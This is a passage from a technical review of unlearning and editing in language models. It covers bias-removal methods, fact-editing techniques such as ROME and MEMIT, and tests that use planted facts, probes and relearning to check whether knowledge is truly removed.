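| Task vector | 56.2 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| SDU | 89.5 | 92.4 | 50.9 |

SDU matches gradient ascent on fairness and loses much less reasoning ability. But the original model got only 42.7 per cent of the clear questions right, when guessing among three options would give 33. Prejudice alone can hardly explain such a low score, since half of BBQ's questions portray the group neutrally or favourably. Much of the gain probably comes from learning how to answer this kind of question. Training on fair answers accounts for most of the gain, while unlearning added about 8 points of overall accuracy for Mistral-7B and 4 for the larger Mixtral-8x7B.

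It is also doubtful that the map located the bias. SDU flips a random share of the marks, and fairness was best when it flipped 15 per cent of them. If the map had marked 5 per cent of the weights, for example, about three quarters of the marks after flipping would be random. The researchers may be right that flipping protects against overfitting, but a map that works better after so much scrambling is weak evidence that biased knowledge is stored in particular weights. They also tested only on BBQ questions like those used in training, so the results don't show whether the model became fairer in other settings.

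### Bias reversal

A model that has learned to avoid "his" after "surgeon" may start to treat every surgeon as a woman. This is called bias reversal, and it leaves the model just as prejudiced in the opposite direction. It happens easily because gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors all push the model one way, with nothing to make them stop at a neutral point. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) gives a mild example, in which the small model TinyBERT's stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 58.2 to 46.2.

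PCGU worked when it always pushed against the pronoun that was more common for the occupation in news articles, whatever the model itself preferred. Yu and colleagues also tried a safeguard that checked at each step which pronoun the model currently preferred and pushed against that one, but the scores stayed close to those of the original models.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, designed their method, BiasUnlearn, to end near neutrality. It minimises

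0.4 × forgetting + 0.4 × retention + 0.2 × KL penalty

The forgetting term is NPO on stereotyped sentences, the retention term is ordinary training on their counterparts, and the penalty covers unrelated sentences. For the surgeon, the first term lowers "his" and the second raises "her", so together they would soon overshoot. The method has three defences against this:

- It adds some of the counterparts to the forget set, so that part of the forgetting works against the rest.
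- It regularly measures the stereotype score for each kind of bias on a small development set. If a score drops below 50, it swaps the forget set and the retain set for that kind and carries on.
- It stops when every score is within 2 points of 50.

The development set has only 50 examples of each kind, so chance alone can easily shift a score by 7 points. The overall scores on the much larger test set were still close to neutral. In the table, "counterparts only" means ordinary training on the opposite sentences with no forgetting, and BiasEdit is a model editing method.

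| Model | Original | Counterparts only | BiasEdit | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.7 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 50.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.3 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2 | 47.6 | 45.9 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 55.2 | 45.2 | 51.7 |

BiasUnlearn lowered the language score by at most 1.4 points. BiasEdit went past neutral on the two larger models and lowered their language scores by 14 to 26 points. The researchers also tested BiasUnlearn on GPT-2 Large with parts of the method removed. The full method had a stereotype score of 53.7 after 1,000 steps. The score was 43.1 without the KL penalty and 44.7 without the added counterparts in the forget set, so both helped prevent reversal. Without the retention term, the language score fell from 93.0 to 57.7.

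The results in the counterparts-only column weaken the idea that correction requires removal. That method only outweighs the stereotypes with opposite examples, yet it achieved most of the improvement. Its results were less even, with Llama 3 left at a gender score of 69.1, and it often did much worse on CrowS-Pairs. But BiasUnlearn trains on the same counterparts, so at least some of its success must also come from outweighing. Liu, Liu and colleagues say that unlearning a bias means making a word equally likely for every group, not completely cutting the link between the word and a group.

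### What a neutral score can hide

Like the scores in Sun's word tests, the stereotype score ignores how strong each preference is, so it can exaggerate a slight one. It can also miss strong ones. A model that always strongly favored describing surgeons and nurses as women would score 50 on a test with equal numbers of items about each, because it would match the stereotype for nurses and contradict it for surgeons. BiasUnlearn swaps its two sets according to the average for a whole kind of bias, so it could stop in that state.

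A model can get a perfect stereotype score of 50 without understanding language. In the PCGU experiments, the small model ALBERT scored 50.0 before debiasing, but its language score was only 56.7. Researchers therefore often multiply the language score by min(S, 100 − S)/50, where S is the stereotype score. For example, a language score of 90 with a stereotype score of 60 gives 90 × 40/50 = 72. The combined score reveals serious damage to a model's language ability, but it doesn't reveal whether the model is neutral only on average.

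Even a model that was neutral on every pair might only be suppressing the association, like Gao's image classifiers with an adjusted final step. Probes, indirect questions and relearning tests could help distinguish suppression from removal. Yu's, Dige's and both of Liu's studies used neither probes nor relearning tests. Yu and colleagues relied on sentence probabilities and a few examples, and warn against reading their scores as clear evidence that bias is gone. SDU's test was a quiz with direct questions about the groups. Dige and colleagues added some sample texts.

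BiasUnlearn had the widest range of tests. When the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B continued texts about gender, GPT-4 judged half of the continuations biased before unlearning and a quarter afterwards. The share fell from 42 to 26 per cent for race and from 52 to 30 per cent for religion. In long conversations, including some designed to mislead the model, the share of biased answers about race fell from 56 to 32 per cent, excluding refusals. These tests are the best evidence that the change extends beyond paired sentences. In shorter conversations, however, the share of biased answers about gender only fell from 22 to 21 per cent.

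Other results are weaker than they look. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that the models could still recognise biased text after unlearning, but the models scored about 0.50 on that yes-or-no task both before and after, which is what guessing would give. They also used different saved versions of each model for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so the near-neutral scores on the two benchmarks come from different versions. Xu and colleagues find that results throughout unlearning research similarly depend on the choice of target, the retained data and the tests for recovery.

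BiasUnlearn stores its changes in a small set of additional weights. In one experiment, the researchers trained these weights on the original Llama 3 8B and then added them to the instruction-trained version, whose stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8. For Mistral, the score fell from 65.2 to 53.6. A correction made for one version of a model thus worked on the other. Before the correction, the instruction-trained models had almost the same scores as the originals, so the later training had hardly affected these preferences. This supports Marin-Llobet's view that such associations survive alignment training, at least in these two models.

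Liu, Liu and colleagues also expect that models built on an unbiased base model will be essentially unbiased. They didn't test this, since they added the correction after instruction training. A test would require training a corrected model further. That would be close to a relearning test, and brief training has often brought back other kinds of supposedly unlearned knowledge.

### Effects on other stereotypes

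Removing one stereotype from a language model often changes others, sometimes for the better, although a precise method should leave them as they were. After models were trained with PCGU on gender and occupations, their scores for race and religion also changed, but inconsistently. For one version of BERT, the religion score ranged from 37.5 to 75.0. Yu and colleagues suggest that different biases may share weights, but say the changes could equally be noise. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* reports more consistent improvements for nationality, religion and physical appearance after debiasing only for gender and race.

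Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran 160 experiments on ten models. Each experiment targeted bias about gender, race, religion or profession. They tested a prompt asking for unbiased answers, BiasEdit, and two methods that subtract a bias direction from the model's activations, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word vectors. The combined StereoSet score improved significantly for the targeted kind of bias in only 20.6 per cent of the experiments. For the other kinds, it got significantly worse in 31.5 per cent of the comparisons.

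The methods often failed at their main task as well. BiasEdit lowered the intended stereotype score in 72.5 per cent of its runs, but the other three did so in only 35 to 45 per cent. Changing the scores at random would have lowered them about half the time. Religion showed the largest side effects in both directions. Chand and colleagues think this is because texts about religion are full of gender roles and ethnic identities, but they note that StereoSet has few examples about religion. This test had only 78, so the score is imprecise.

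Averages can hide such side effects. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO to train three models on BBQ questions about gender, then tested them on every category. Overall accuracy rose in every category for all three models. But on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, where the right answer is that it can't be determined, accuracy fell significantly in all three. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also fell on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability. Half of the training questions were unambiguous, and training rewarded the models for naming a person in response to them. This may have made the models more likely to name someone in other categories even without evidence. Some of the overall gain had little to do with fairness, since Mistral 7B often failed to answer in the required format before training.

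When other stereotypes weaken, that is usually counted as a bonus, but it could also be a sign of damage. *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) shows how this might happen in image generators. The researchers used three methods to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 forget individual people, dog breeds and scenes. One method, for example, made the model forget George W. Bush by training it to draw a child instead. The researchers weren't trying to reduce bias, but they measured associations such as the one between men and politicians before and after the forgetting, using a version of the Implicit Association Test for images.

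The associations tended to weaken with every method and for all three kinds of target, and stereotyped ones weakened most. Benitez Pereira and colleagues think unlearning harmed the model's knowledge in general, including its knowledge of stereotypes. General damage would be enough to explain the larger drop for stereotypes. If it takes a fifth off every association, one with a strength of 0.6 loses 0.12, while one of 0.1 loses only 0.02.

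The damage also depended on the retain set. In a small test, the researchers made the model forget football fields. The match between pictures of indoor basketball courts and their descriptions fell by 0.1 points when the retain set included other sports scenes, and by 15.5 points when it included none. Removing a model's link between surgeons and men might similarly require a retain set with plenty of sentences that use words whose meaning includes gender, such as "father" or "queen".

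General damage could also explain some of the improvements in language models, since a stereotype score drifts towards 50 when a model gets worse at telling sentences apart. This is unlikely for BiasUnlearn, which hardly affected the language score, but more likely for PCGU on LLaMA-2. Researchers could check by using the same method to make a model forget something unrelated, such as football, and measuring how far its stereotype score falls. Ilharco and colleagues ran a similar test by adding a random vector of the same size as their task vector, and the share of toxic text stayed at 4.8 per cent. But perplexity didn't change either, so the test doesn't show what damage alone would have done.

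## Replacing outdated facts in language models

A fact should be easier to correct than a stereotype, because people disagree about how an unbiased model should describe nurses but not about who a company's new chief executive is. Language models give outdated answers to such factual questions because their training text stops at some date. Retraining on newer text is expensive, so many researchers, including Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, have worked on model editing, a small direct change to the weights meant to replace one stored fact.

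Most tests of model editing replace a true fact with a false one, such as changing "Marie Curie discovered radium" to "Marie Curie discovered krypton". The model is unlikely to have learned the false claim from its training text, so if it answers "krypton" when asked what Curie discovered, the edit must be responsible.

### Finding the layer that matters

The best-known editing method is ROME, short for rank-one model editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which carries information between words, and a feed-forward part, which works on one word at a time. ROME's first task is to find out which parts matter for recalling facts, using a procedure called causal tracing:

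1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its internal values. The model answers "Seattle".
2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved value at one word and one layer. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single value in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring the feed-forward parts of the middle layers recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that these feed-forward parts retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes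 the end of its name. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the procedure on Google's Gemma-2-2B to choose which layers to edit.

### A rank-one change

ROME treats one weight matrix W in the chosen layer as a store of keys and values. The key k is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the value v = Wk is what the layer adds to the model's calculation in response. The Curie edit has three steps:

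1. Find the key. Run the model on "Marie Curie" after 50 random snippets of text, and average the numbers that reach W.
2. Find the new value. Without changing any weights, search for a value v* that makes the model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Marie Curie is a".
3. Change W so that the key k now gives v*, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible.

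The formula for the last step is

new W = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C records which directions keys commonly use, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains, and mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one.

Suppose keys and values had only two entries and C made no difference. Curie's key is (0.6, 0.8), the value for radium is (1, 0), and the value for krypton is (0, 1). The edit then changes the layer's output for any key q by (−1, 1) times the dot product of q with Curie's key. For Curie that product is 1, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The product is 0 for a person with the key (0.8, −0.6), whose output stays the same, but 0.96 for a person with the key (0.8, 0.6), whose output changes almost as much as Curie's. C reduces this spillover by making the change smaller along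 directions that many keys share.

The edit subtracts the value for radium and adds the value for krypton, which removes the old association at this key in this layer. But other layers may still supply the old association, and so may other keys, such as the one for "radium".

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the model gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary training on the new fact lowered that figure to 40.4 per cent. ROME's edits also affected other text about the subject. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to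 medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, makes thousands together. It looks for the weights with the smallest total squared error on the old and new associations combined. If the columns of K are the new keys and the columns of R are the gaps between the desired values and the current ones, the change to a layer is

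R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME and also sets how strongly to protect the old associations.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. The edit to layer 3 is meant to make a sixth of the required change, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 makes up the rest.

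Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 false facts from the CounterFact dataset into GPT-J. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 98.9 per cent of the time, and 88.6 per cent of the time when the prompt was reworded. Accuracy on similar subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. When ROME made the 10,000 edits one after another, the new answer was more probable only half the time. Meng and colleagues also used MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts, which is closer to real updating, and the share of correct answers rose from 26.4 to 96.7 per cent.

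### Bringing the old answer back

All these scores measure the model's answers. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked whether the old fact is still in the model after the edit. They trained a mask, a list of zeros and ones that determines which individual weights in the edited layer are switched off. They trained it to make the old answer more likely than the new one while switching off few weights and keeping the model's other behaviour close to the original.

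A single mask would work for many edits only if those edits changed the model in similar ways. The researchers trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits and tested it on 1,700 others. Before masking, GPT-2 XL preferred the old answer in only 0.2 per cent of cases. The table shows how often each model preferred the old answer after masking, for edits not used in training.

| Model | ROME: weights switched off | ROME: old answer preferred | MEMIT: weights switched off | MEMIT: old answer preferred |
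|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 4.5% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 8.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 7.9% | 70% |

The mask also reversed edits to kinds of fact absent from its training, 77 per cent of them in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama.

Holmov and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the edits. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit makes the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal. Attention in later layers carries this signal into the answer, so "krypton" replaces "radium". The later feed-forward layers still contribute to the old answer much as before. Applying the mask removes the extra attention, and the model returns to the old answer. When the researchers kept the mask on during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so most edits seem to need the masked weights.

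They call this suppression, but it is closer to outweighing in the sense used here, because a stronger signal overrides "radium" and no filter blocks it. Either way, the edit has not removed the old fact.

The mask could hardly have stored the answers to 1,700 facts it wasn't trained on, so they must have come from the model. It's less clear that the model had stored each one. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the true answers an average probability of only 4.5 per cent, so it can't have stored many of them well. Some answers are also easy to guess, such as the mother tongue of a person with a French name. The blocking result might have another explanation too, because switching off any tenth of the layer might hinder ROME. Switching off randomly chosen weights would test this.

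In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (November 2026), Baser, Yeo and colleagues recovered old answers from edited models without changing any weights. They put a learned prefix, a short series of numbers that acts like extra words, before the question. Across three models and five editing methods, it restored the unedited model's top answer for 80 per cent of facts not used to train the prefix. A prefix of ordinary text did so for 49 per cent.

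However, the prefix also helped unedited models, raising their average score on factual questions from 35.8 to 55.1 per cent. The share of answers that began with the expected name rose even more, from 21.1 to 50.9 per cent, so the prefix probably helps partly by making models answer directly. The 80 per cent therefore measures a mixture of undoing edits, better recall and perhaps better guessing.

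Some evidence suggests that the prefix weakens the edits. In models edited with MEMIT, it reduced the size of the edit's contribution by 64 to 87 per cent, but the reduction was about as large for facts that did not come back. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a cause, and that recovering an answer doesn't prove the old knowledge is intact. Still, their result shows that an edit can pass the usual tests and fail when the input changes, much as a rat's fear can return in a new cage.

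### When an edit wears off

If an edit only covers up the old fact, we might expect that fact to return as the edit fades. Wen and Zhang (2025) tested this in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL that Apple had developed Windows Mobile 6.5, then trained the model further on unrelated web text. The edit cut the probability of "Microsoft" from 26 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent and raised that of "Apple" to 99 per cent. After two passes through the new text, "Apple" had dropped out of the top three answers, but "Microsoft" had not returned to them. The top answer was "Intel", at 25 per cent, followed by "Nokia" and "Google".

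This was typical of the 50 edits Wen and Zhang tried, and they conclude that ROME is good at erasing old knowledge. The formula suggests another explanation. An edit both adds the new value and subtracts the old one, and further training might weaken the addition while the subtraction continues to suppress "Microsoft". The old fact could then still be available from other layers, as Holmov's results suggest, without becoming the most likely answer. Wen and Zhang's experiment is evidence against the idea that an edit only hides the old fact until further training exposes it, but it doesn't show that the old fact was erased.

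In the experiment, facts from the original training also survived the extra training much better than edited facts did, even though the model's confidence in them had been lower. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found similar fading in a study of 254 combinations of models, editing methods and further training, but the amount varied widely. The worst cases lost about half or more of the successful edits, while in a few the success rate rose slightly. Here too, the old answer often failed to return. For example, a model edited to say that an engraver worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris switched to London.

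One of their experiments supports the view that an edit depends on how the rest of the model responds to it. They made 100 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, a method that confines its changes to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. They then trained only the unedited layers, and the edits' success rate fell from 96 to 72 per cent even though the edited weights stayed the same. However, Wen and Zhang found that GPT-2 XL kept ROME edits better when further training did not change the edited layer, so the effect may depend on the model and the method.

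### Why related facts stay the same

After the Curie edit, a model may still answer "Marie Curie" when someone asks who discovered radium, because that question starts from the key for "radium", which the edit did not change. Meng and colleagues note that their edits work in one direction, so changing a fact and its reverse takes two edits.

Real updates have the same problem. If a country elects a new president, an edit can change the name that follows "The president is", but the model may still give the former president's party or spouse. ROME searches for a value that makes the model complete one prompt correctly, and does not determine what else must change. The model learned about the president's spouse from separate sentences and stores that fact separately, just as Abe held his belief about Ms Smith's vote separately.

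Holmov and colleagues add that the old facts remain stored, so questions that don't trigger the edit can still draw on them. This partly supports the claim about removal, because a model can answer "krypton" to one question and rely on radium in the next. But removing the old fact would not be enough, because a model that had completely lost the link between Curie and radium would still lack the information about who discovered radium instead.

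*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often don't know what an edit should change. It treats editing as belief revision and lists 12 problems with it. The Levi identity, which removes a conflicting belief before adding the new one, doesn't determine which other beliefs must be removed. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from another country. The Curie edit raises similar questions, such as whether she would still have won her 1911 Nobel Prize, which was for discovering radium and polonium.

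An edit is usually a single sentence with no source or date, so the model has no information about how reliable it is. The right conclusions to draw from an edit also depend on the model's other beliefs, which researchers rarely check. Test writers can also struggle to determine the correct answer. For example, learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Hase and colleagues further object to testing edits by replacing true answers with false ones, since earlier work found that correcting a model's mistakes is harder.

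Other doubts are about whether language models have beliefs to revise. A model trained on text by many authors may imitate people with different beliefs, so it's unclear whose belief an edit changes. Training on fixed text also gives a model no practice in revising beliefs. Its confidence can be edited in two places, because a model can express 80 per cent certainty by assigning an answer that probability or by writing that it is 80 per cent sure.

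### A test against Bayes' rule

To get an exact standard, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world. They generated text containing 100,000 facts, with known connections between some of them. For example, where a person studied affects what job they are likely to have. They trained a small language model on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which could calculate how an edit to one fact should affect the others. For jobs, the calculation is

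P(job) = sum over schools of P(job | school) × P(school)

Suppose 70 per cent of graduates of a new school become politicians, compared with 10 per cent of those from the old one. If an edit makes it 95 per cent likely that someone attended the new school, the chance that she is a politician should become 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 67 per cent.

In one test, an edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university. The language model learned the new university but did not update her most likely job from Hollywood producer to politician. It did not even treat the new fact as correct when the sentence ended with "is true". Across all the cases where an edit should have changed a dependent fact, the model got the edited fact right every time but the dependent fact right only 1 per cent of the time. It still answered most questions about other people correctly.

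The result is striking, but the standard is debatable. The Bayesian model infers Coates's job only from her school and ignores the training sentences that stated it directly. A reader who learned that she had studied elsewhere could reasonably still believe that she produced films. Inferring a person's job from her group also resembles a stereotype about nurses, which infers a person's group from her job, so a perfect score here isn't always desirable in a fair model. The language model was also tiny, and it handled logical words such as "not" badly even before the edits. The editing method was a rank-one form of ordinary training, not ROME, although other studies have found the two comparable.

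### Supplying current documents

Another way to correct an outdated fact is to give the model a current document with each question, without changing its weights. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) introduces a version called LightEdit, which stores new facts as sentences outside the model. For each question, a search finds the closest entries, and a second small model discards any irrelevant ones. LightEdit adds the remaining entries to the prompt and lowers the probability of the first part of the old answer. If no entry is relevant, the model answers as usual.

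Jung and colleagues compared LightEdit with other methods when edits arrive one after another, as they would in practice. The table gives percentages for CounterFact.

| Method | New fact correct | Correct when reworded | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 71.4 | 64.1 | 53.3 |
| LightEdit | 99.7 | 81.4 | 97.8 |

MEMIT can edit 10,000 facts in one batch, but in these tests, repeated changes to the weights ruined the model. LightEdit avoids this problem because it never changes the weights.

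In this report's terms, the document outweighs the old fact, and lowering the old answer's probability suppresses it. Neither method removes anything from the model. If the search misses the right entry or someone switches the memory off, the old answer returns immediately. Models also don't always follow the documents they receive, as Zeng and colleagues found with revised medical guidelines.

Leaving an outdated fact in place is usually reasonable because, like the old kidney formula, it still helps a model answer questions about the past. The model goes wrong when it gives the old answer to a question about today. Adding a date and a source to each document can prevent this, and also supplies some of the context that Hase and colleagues find missing from edits. When the fact changes again, the owner can delete the old entry from the memory without having to find every trace of it in the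 weights.

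## Checking removal with planted facts

Even when an edited model gives the new answer, researchers can't easily tell how much of the old fact remains, because they don't know how the model would behave if it had never learned that fact. Finding out would mean retraining it without any text that supports the fact, which is expensive and often impossible. Researchers avoid this problem by planting invented facts in a model's training data and then trying to remove them from the trained model. Because these facts appear nowhere else, the same training without them produces a model that has certainly never learned them. If the removal succeeds, the edited model should behave like the one that never learned the facts.

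### Two hundred invented authors

The best-known test of this kind is TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues published in 2024. It contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on the full set, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. The retrained reference is a model trained only on the remaining authors.

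TOFU's main score, forget quality, measures how closely the unlearned model's answers match those of the reference model. Because this is still a behavioural test, a model might pass it and keep the facts. Later researchers have therefore used planted facts to test for knowledge that doesn't show in the model's ordinary answers.

### New wording, probes, relearning and rounding

The simplest addition to a removal test is to ask the question differently. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) planted eight invented facts at a time in nine small language models, then tried to make the models forget four of the facts and keep the other four. Without the kept facts, anyone could pass the test by restoring the model saved before the planting. Five random versions of each experiment gave 45 settings, each with its own retrained reference, and they made 820 unlearned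 models in all.

They first compared these models with the references using the phrasings from training, as is usual, and then asked about the forgotten facts in new words. On the reworded questions, the models that had seemed adequate had a loss 2.82 lower than if they had never learned the facts, which corresponds to probabilities about 17 times as high. Gradient ascent, NPO and a third method that trains on particular sentences mostly suppressed the phrasings they were trained on. When asked in new words, 77 to 87 per cent of the models they produced still showed knowledge of the facts. Methods that change the weights more directly, such as subtracting a task vector, worked better across phrasings but did more damage to facts the models should have kept.

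In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (January 2026) used probes to measure residual knowledge, meaning information about the forget set that both the original and unlearned models contain. They trained one probe on each model's internal values to predict whether a TOFU question was about a forgotten author, and required the two probes to agree. They counted whatever the probes could predict under this condition as residual knowledge. The table gives the results for Llama 8B. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and RMU disrupts the model's internal values on the forget set.

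| Method | Forget quality | Removed (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

SimNPO and RMU have almost the same forget quality, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual knowledge. The probes did not succeed on the reference, but they would have if they had only picked up on how the questions were written.

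The ranking of the methods was the same in the two other models tested, but the exact numbers are less reliable. By the audit's definitions, the removed and residual information should add up to what the original model contained. All five methods started from the same model, so the sum should be the same for each. But it is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so at least some of the estimates must be substantially wrong.

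A low probe score doesn't guarantee that the knowledge will stay removed. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran a relearning test on Llama 3.1 8B with a different, multiple-choice benchmark. After brief further training, the model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subject. The two results come from different data, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason to use both tests.

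The last test reduces the model's numerical precision. Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and research that Ataee and Triantafillou cite found that this can bring back supposedly unlearned knowledge. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.5 and erases the change. Methods that change the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, are especially vulnerable. Because rounding is a routine step before release, the forgotten facts can return without anyone attacking the model.

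### Separating old knowledge from new

A relearning test needs the retrained reference as a control, because the extra training can teach the model what the test is meant to detect. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, give the reference the same test and subtract its result. For example, if an unlearned image classifier regains 60 per cent accuracy on birds and the reference reaches 45 per cent, only the 15-point difference is evidence of leftover knowledge. In their experiments, several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some exceeded the reference's result.

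Further training also changes a model in ways that have nothing to do with the forgotten facts. Yang and Yeung removed the facts, taught them again, and measured how far the model's predictions on other text had moved from those of the original. A large difference was supposed to indicate damage from the unlearning. But when they gave the extra training to the original model, which already knew the facts, its predictions also moved, by more than the permitted amount in 31 of the 45 settings. The movement grew with the amount of training. They therefore subtracted it from the results of the unlearned models.

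Planted facts must also be hard to guess. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) planted short invented texts ("secrets") in a small language model and checked how often someone could produce them without using that model. Guessing reproduced 32.1 per cent of the more predictable secrets and none of the 39 least predictable ones, so recovering a predictable secret doesn't show that the model kept it.

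A model can also fail to relearn because it is broken, so poor relearning alone doesn't show that the facts were removed. In Ataee and Triantafillou's relearning test, models treated with three methods regained at most about 1 percentage point of accuracy. Unlearning had also ruined these models' performance on unrelated text, so they could no longer learn much from brief training.

The last control is to use enough comparison facts to detect a failure. For each unlearned model, Yang and Yeung compared the facts it was meant to forget with similar facts that no model had ever learned. If the forgotten facts still scored as more familiar, the model had not fully forgotten them. At first they used four facts of each kind. The clearest possible failure is that all four forgotten facts rank as more familiar than all four comparison facts, which happens by chance once in 70 times because there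 are 70 ways to choose four items from eight. But they were testing up to 20 models in each setting, so to keep false alarms below 5 per cent they needed a result rarer than 1 in 400. No model could therefore have failed, however much it retained, and none of the 820 did. With 16 comparison facts, the clearest failure has a chance of 1 in 4,845, and 498 of the 820 models failed.

This fix took little extra work, because the added controls need no training. When an unlearned model is reported to have passed a test, readers should check that a model that still held the fact would have failed it.

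### When the reference fails

In a July 2026 paper, Yang and Yeung certified a model only if it passed the comparison with never-learned facts and met fixed limits for accuracy on the kept facts and performance on the round trip. Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models passed all three checks. Their most awkward result was that the retrained reference passed in only 1 of the 45 settings. Even the original model, from which nothing had been removed, failed the check on kept facts in 41 settings, because it had never learned them as well as the limit required.

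The researchers then set new limits based on how the references performed, allowing for variation between retrainings. When they retrained the same reference several times, its loss on a given fact could shift by about 0.9 in a typical family of models and by 2.9 in the most variable one. Under the new limits, 38 unlearned models passed, in 15 of the 45 settings.

Even a third of the settings is a generous count, because 29 of the 38 models belonged to the Qwen family, which had the most variable retraining and therefore the loosest limits. With the tightest family's limit applied to every model, only four passed. The new limits also depend on the retrained reference, which someone deleting a real record would not have, and they don't measure how quickly the facts come back.

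Yang and Yeung also built models that deliberately suppressed the forgotten answers by lowering their scores at the output, while still holding every fact. In 12 of the 45 settings, such a model passed every check based only on its answers, because the lowered scores happened to be close to the reference's. A relearning test would have detected the suppression, since the knowledge was intact.

### A planted secret that survived

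An August 2026 experiment by Che and colleagues shows how a checker can pass a model that has forgotten only half of what it was meant to forget. They planted two kinds of secret in each of two language models with about 1.5 billion parameters, then ran NPO or gradient difference until a checker reported that the model had forgotten both kinds, which happened in all four combinations of model and method.

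The report was mostly right about the first kind of secret. Before unlearning, the researchers could recover these secrets 92 per cent of the time from one model and 83 per cent from the other. Afterwards, they could recover them at most 12 per cent of the time. But they could still recover the second kind every time in three of the four combinations, and 81 per cent of the time in the fourth.

The checker tested for each secret in only one context, but the second kind was available in another. The retain set still included text that supported the secret in that second context, so the training meant to protect the model's other knowledge also protected the secret. Unlearning had worked as specified, but the specification left out part of what needed to be removed. The same could easily happen with a stereotype, since a retain set of ordinary text will contain plenty of support for it.

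### Looking at where the model changed

TRIAGE, which Ataee and Triantafillou introduced in September 2026, examines what unlearning does to the weights. For each weight, it squares the slope of the loss on each text and averages the squares over many texts. A high value means that the model's predictions on those texts depend strongly on that weight. TRIAGE then measures how much these values change during unlearning for the forget set, for closely related text that the model should keep, and for unrelated text. The related text makes the test stricter, because a method that removes an author's biography but also damages what the model knows about other authors would look precise if it were tested only on unrelated articles.

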